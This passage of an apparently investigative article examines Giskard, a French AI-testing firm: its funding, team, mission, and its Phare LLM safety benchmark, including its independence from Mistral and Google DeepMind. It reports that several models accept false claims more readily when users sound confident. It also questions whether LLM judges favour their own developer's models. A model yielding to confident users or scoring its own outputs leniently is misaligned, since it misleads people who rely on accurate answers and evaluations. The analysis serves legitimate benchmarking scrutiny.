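| Share of blocked requests | 60 | 40% | 0.6% |
| Share of legitimate requests | 3,960 | 98% | 40% |

The company's own version is more plausible, since few banks would keep a filter that turned away two in five legitimate customers. Tech.eu may have misreported the claim. But neither article identifies the guardrails, gives the number of requests or describes the test behind the figure, and "up to" makes it a worst case. In its description of a live session on Guards, Giskard says only that traditional guardrails "frequently" block legitimate requests. Neither article gives a false-positive rate for Guards itself, which a buyer would need for a comparison.

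### What Giskard kept from its classical tools

Giskard's software still generates test cases, reports the failures and turns them into tests for the next version. The move to language-model testing may even have helped business staff. A compliance officer can write a rule such as "the chatbot must decline to recommend an investment" and understand why an answer broke it, which is closer to the founders' original aim than a drift score was.

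Version 3 of the free library drops the older suite of machine-learning tests and the tabular scan, which removes most of the statistical testing. The older tools mostly counted errors against known answers. Their replacements often rely on a language model to judge outputs, and users have to work out for themselves how far to trust its judgments.

Giskard restored limited support for classical models in Hub 3.0, released on 1 September 2026. The Hub had been built around chatbots, but it can now test any system that exchanges structured data, including a classifier. A bank could connect its fraud model and check that it labels a particular payment correctly. But if the model missed most fraud at night, the bank would discover this only if someone there thought to test night-time payments.

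## Funding, team and stated mission

By Giskard's own figures, it received €7.5 million in outside funding between 2022 and 2024, four-fifths of it from public bodies.

| Date | Amount | Funder | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | €1.5 million | Elaia, Bessemer Venture Partners and individual investors | Investment |
| 2023 | €3 million (company's figure) | European Commission | Grant, probably with some investment |
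| 2024 | €3 million (company's figure) | Bpifrance, the French public investment bank | Grant |

### Investors and grants

Combessie named ten individual investors when announcing the 2022 round. They included Christine Balagué, one of John-Mathews's co-authors on fairness, and Julien Chaumond, chief technology officer of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Tech.eu reported the same total. Techleap's start-up database includes an estimate by the data firm Dealroom that Giskard was then worth $7 million to $10 million.

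Giskard's *History, Vision & Values* describes the 2023 funding as a "strategic investment" from the European Commission for an online platform to automate compliance with the EU AI Act. The funding came through the EIC Accelerator, an EU programme that can give a start-up a grant, buy shares in it, or do both. CORDIS lists Giskard's project under "blended finance", which combines the two.

At most €2.5 million of the €3 million can have been a grant. The European Innovation Council (2022), which runs the programme, set that limit for 2023 and capped share purchases at €15 million. Its *Guide for Applicants V3.0* limits grants to 70% of a project's eligible costs, so a project needed about €3.6 million in eligible costs to qualify for the full grant. Techleap's entry lists a grant of €2.5 million. If that is right, the other €0.5 million was probably an investment, either paid or planned.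 Planned investments were far from certain. Some winners took the grant first and could seek investment after reaching agreed milestones, but Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* reports that only 14 of 162 such companies had reached the proposal stage.

Giskard's project began in September 2023, which is consistent with funding from the round that closed that March. According to UKRO's *Latest EIC Accelerator Call Results Announced*, juries of investors and entrepreneurs interviewed 139 of the 551 applicants in that round and chose 51, which shared €260 million. Giskard's award was fairly small compared with the average of about €5.1 million, but fewer than one in ten applicants received funding.

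It is less clear whether Giskard received all of the Bpifrance money. Giskard says it won the €3 million "to lead research in evaluation & mitigation" of LLMs as part of a consortium. This suggests that the sum was Giskard's own share, and Giskard also says on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle that it received French government funding itself. But the €3 million could still have been the total for several partners. The French government's press release on the winners, *FRANCE 2030* (2024), gives no amount for this competition, although it gives €40 million for another one on embedded AI. If the partners shared the €3 million, Giskard's own funding was less than €7.5 million.

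### What the EU project planned and reported

In the project plan on CORDIS, Giskard promised to improve its testing software and extend it to computer vision and time series such as daily sales figures. In the public summary of the project's first ten months, also on CORDIS, Giskard reported different work: automatic bias detection, a catalogue of ready-made tests, and a tool that generates artificial data for unusual cases. It had also applied for two patents.

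The summary doesn't mention time series, computer vision or language models, although Giskard launched version 2 of its library, with the LLM scan, two months into the project. The company may have done such work later or left it out of a short text, but the reported results mostly continued work on the classical tools from before the grant.

### ArGiMi

The Bpifrance grant supported Giskard's work in ArGiMi, a research project named after Artefact, Giskard and Mistral AI. Mistral develops language models in Paris, and Artefact is a data and AI consulting firm. Bpifrance opened the competition in October 2023 under France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan, and the government announced seven winners in May 2024.

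The ArGiMi consortium partners planned to build French-language models for businesses. Mistral would develop the models, Artefact would integrate them into companies' applications, and Giskard would lead the evaluation. Rivera Campos (2024), in *Giskard leads GenAI Evaluation in France 2030's ArGiMi Consortium*, promised that the results would include open-source evaluation methods. The partners justified the project partly by saying that only 5% of generative AI projects reach production, but cited no source for the figure.

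Two public institutions, the national audiovisual institute (INA) and the national library (BnF), also joined. Artefact promised in *ARGIMI consortium wins Bpifrance call for projects in generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that data from both would "enrich" the language models. INA's *Argimi project* describes a more limited role, in which INA's own researchers adapt and evaluate models on its computers. It says INA will not share its recordings, its transcripts or the resulting models, even with its partners. INA and the BnF are also studying whether the law allows anyone to train models on such collections. Giskard therefore leads the project's evaluation without access to the models that INA trains on its archive.

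The project was due to last two years. Giskard's research plan for that period covered finding faults in AI agents ("red-teaming") and reducing them ("blue-teaming"). The company also advertised a research project on fast guardrails that customers could adapt to their industry, a description that fits the later Giskard Guards.

Giskard continued to seek public research funding in 2026. In a profile on b2match, a site where organisations find project partners, it offered to lead or contribute to the evaluation work in two EU-funded research projects, one of them on AI agents.

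### From two people to about two dozen

Combessie and John-Mathews were working on Giskard by themselves in September 2021. The company publishes its code on GitHub, and its sponsorship page there listed ten people in June 2024, though these may have been only some of the staff. Its team page listed 14 in December 2025.

Business directories give higher numbers. Motherbase estimated 25 employees in April 2025, and Built In listed 27 in June 2026. Neither explains how it counted, and team pages often leave people out, so the company probably had between 14 and 30 people in 2026.

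The team was research-heavy for its size. Six of the 14 people on the December 2025 page had doctorates, while one person ran sales and another ran marketing. Giskard's job advertisement *Customer Success Manager* promises every permanent employee a "significant equity package", a common way for start-ups to compete with employers that pay more.

Matteo Dora, the "mattbit" who answered criticism of the tabular scan, joined in 2023 as a machine-learning researcher and became chief technology officer in 2024. Combessie was still sole chief executive in June 2024, with John-Mathews as chief product officer, but by December 2025 they were co-chief executives. Avtomonov, the chief technology officer in December 2022, does not appear among the staff on the 2024 or 2025 page.

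### How the mission changed

In December 2022, Combessie described the company's mission as "empowering companies to ensure the quality of all AI models". Covering all models was still an ambition. The same announcement also set out a broader vision of responsible AI that serves business performance and respects citizens' rights.

That vision was still on Giskard's website three years later. By then the company promised "quality, security & compliance" instead of quality alone, which suited customers worried about prompt injection and the AI Act. The job advertisement for a customer success manager repeats the vision but describes the product as a testing platform for LLM agents rather than "all AI models".

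In another b2match profile from 2026, Giskard says it defends "an AI that can be trusted by its makers and users". It promises to help companies deploy AI agents through safety research and leading standards for testing. This version drops citizens and their rights, which leaves out people affected by AI systems they may never use, such as someone whose loan application is rejected by one. Trust is also a looser goal than quality, because people can trust a system that works badly.

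Giskard began to emphasize European sovereignty when it launched Guards. John-Mathews told Tech.eu in 2026 that the company wanted to turn European AI governance into "actual products and enforceable systems". In practice, this means a European supplier with its own technology, which customers can run on their own machines. Giskard had earlier told the EU that it aimed to become the leading European software provider for companies preparing for the AI Act. The emphasis on sovereignty added a concern with who supplies and controls the software. Giskard still works with American firms, and its website lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners.

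### Phare

Giskard launched Phare (Potential Harm Assessment & Risk Evaluation), its public benchmark of LLM safety, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with Google DeepMind as research partner. Phare tests models in English, French and Spanish for hallucination, social bias, harmful content and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Giskard's researchers generate questions from collected material, such as news articles and satirical websites, and people review them before use. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Phare*. Ten models became significantly worse at rejecting false claims when the user sounded confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. Instructions to answer briefly made 11 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Both results include a Benjamini-Hochberg correction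 for chance findings. By July 2026, Phare covered 71 models, according to Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs*.

### Is Giskard an independent third party?

Giskard argues that organisations separate from AI developers should evaluate AI models, as a check on those developers. On its Open Collective donation page, *Phare LLM Benchmark*, it adds that safety evaluations "should not be owned by tech giants". The argument is reasonable, because a developer that designs its own tests can choose ones its model will pass. Giskard is a separate company and does not sell models that compete with those it ranks.

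Giskard has close ties to two of the developers it evaluates. On b2match, it says it "leads third-party safety evaluation" of Mistral's upcoming models through the Bpifrance project. But Mistral is its partner in that project, and Tech.eu lists Mistral as a user of Giskard's testing platform. In product testing, a third party usually has no stake in the product as maker or buyer. An evaluator inside the team that develops a model can do useful work, but "third-party" overstates its independence.

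Charles Gorintin, one of the 2022 investors, is another link between Giskard and Mistral. Combessie described him at the time as chief technology officer of the health insurer Alan. Mistral did not exist until 2023, so Gorintin was not one of its founders when he invested. Giskard's website later called him "Co-founder of Alan & Mistral AI". Artefact's press release names three other people as Mistral's co-founders, so his role may have been smaller than theirs. The link still matters because a person connected to Mistral may gain if both companies do well.

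Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge funding for Phare from Google DeepMind, the European Innovation Council and Bpifrance. Built In also lists Google DeepMind as a Giskard client. In *Toward Secure & Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 joint presentation by Google DeepMind and Giskard, Bursztein and Dora called Phare independent and explained that it ran on LMEval, Google's evaluation software. Their detailed example of stereotyping came from GPT-4o, made by Google's competitor OpenAI. When asked for stories about people with high incomes, GPT-4o wrote about men 93% of the time. One example is not evidence of bias against OpenAI, but it is relevant that Google DeepMind helped to choose it.

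Google also had the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* leaderboard in July 2025. Le Jeune and colleagues used the same model as one of three judges, along with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score answers about facts and harmful behaviour. The majority decided, so one judge's vote mattered only when the other two disagreed. If they disagreed on 100 of a model's 1,000 answers, and a fair third judge would have accepted half of those, a judge that always favoured the model would raise its score by five percentage points, enough to reorder a close ranking.

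Le Jeune and colleagues had people check about 100 scored answers for each part of the hallucination and harmful-content tests. That can show whether the judges are broadly reliable, but it amounts to only about six answers per model if spread evenly over 17 models, too few to show whether a judge favours its own developer's models. The tests of whether models use software tools correctly are less exposed to this problem because ordinary code does most of the scoring.

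The bias test uses the model being tested as one of the judges. The researchers look for patterns in the model's stories, such as engineers who are usually men, and then have it classify each pattern as a harmful stereotype or not. Its score is the share of patterns it classifies as not harmful stereotypes. A model that put every pattern in that group would score 100%, however stereotyped its stories were. Giskard announced a "more advanced methodology" for this test in July 2025.

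As safeguards, Giskard promises in its *Phare Benchmark Principles* to keep full control of the benchmark's design and to share its findings with developers before publication, so they have time to fix a dangerous weakness before others learn of it. Giskard has also released the evaluation code and about 4,800 test samples, so outsiders can repeat part of the work and look for favouritism.

About 13,500 more samples are private to keep developers from training their models on the questions, but this also prevents outsiders from fully checking scores based on those samples. Anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers still has to send the questions there. Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in August 2026 that uses encrypted computing to hide an outside evaluator's questions from Google and Google's model from the evaluator. Phare's principles include no comparable protection.

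Giskard's donation terms on Open Collective do not exclude or limit money from the AI developers whose models it tests. A company that gives €10,000 a month receives a joint press release and webinar, and a donor can support a new test module for €200,000. The site makes donations public, which helps readers spot conflicts of interest, but it does not show what the same companies may pay Giskard as customers.
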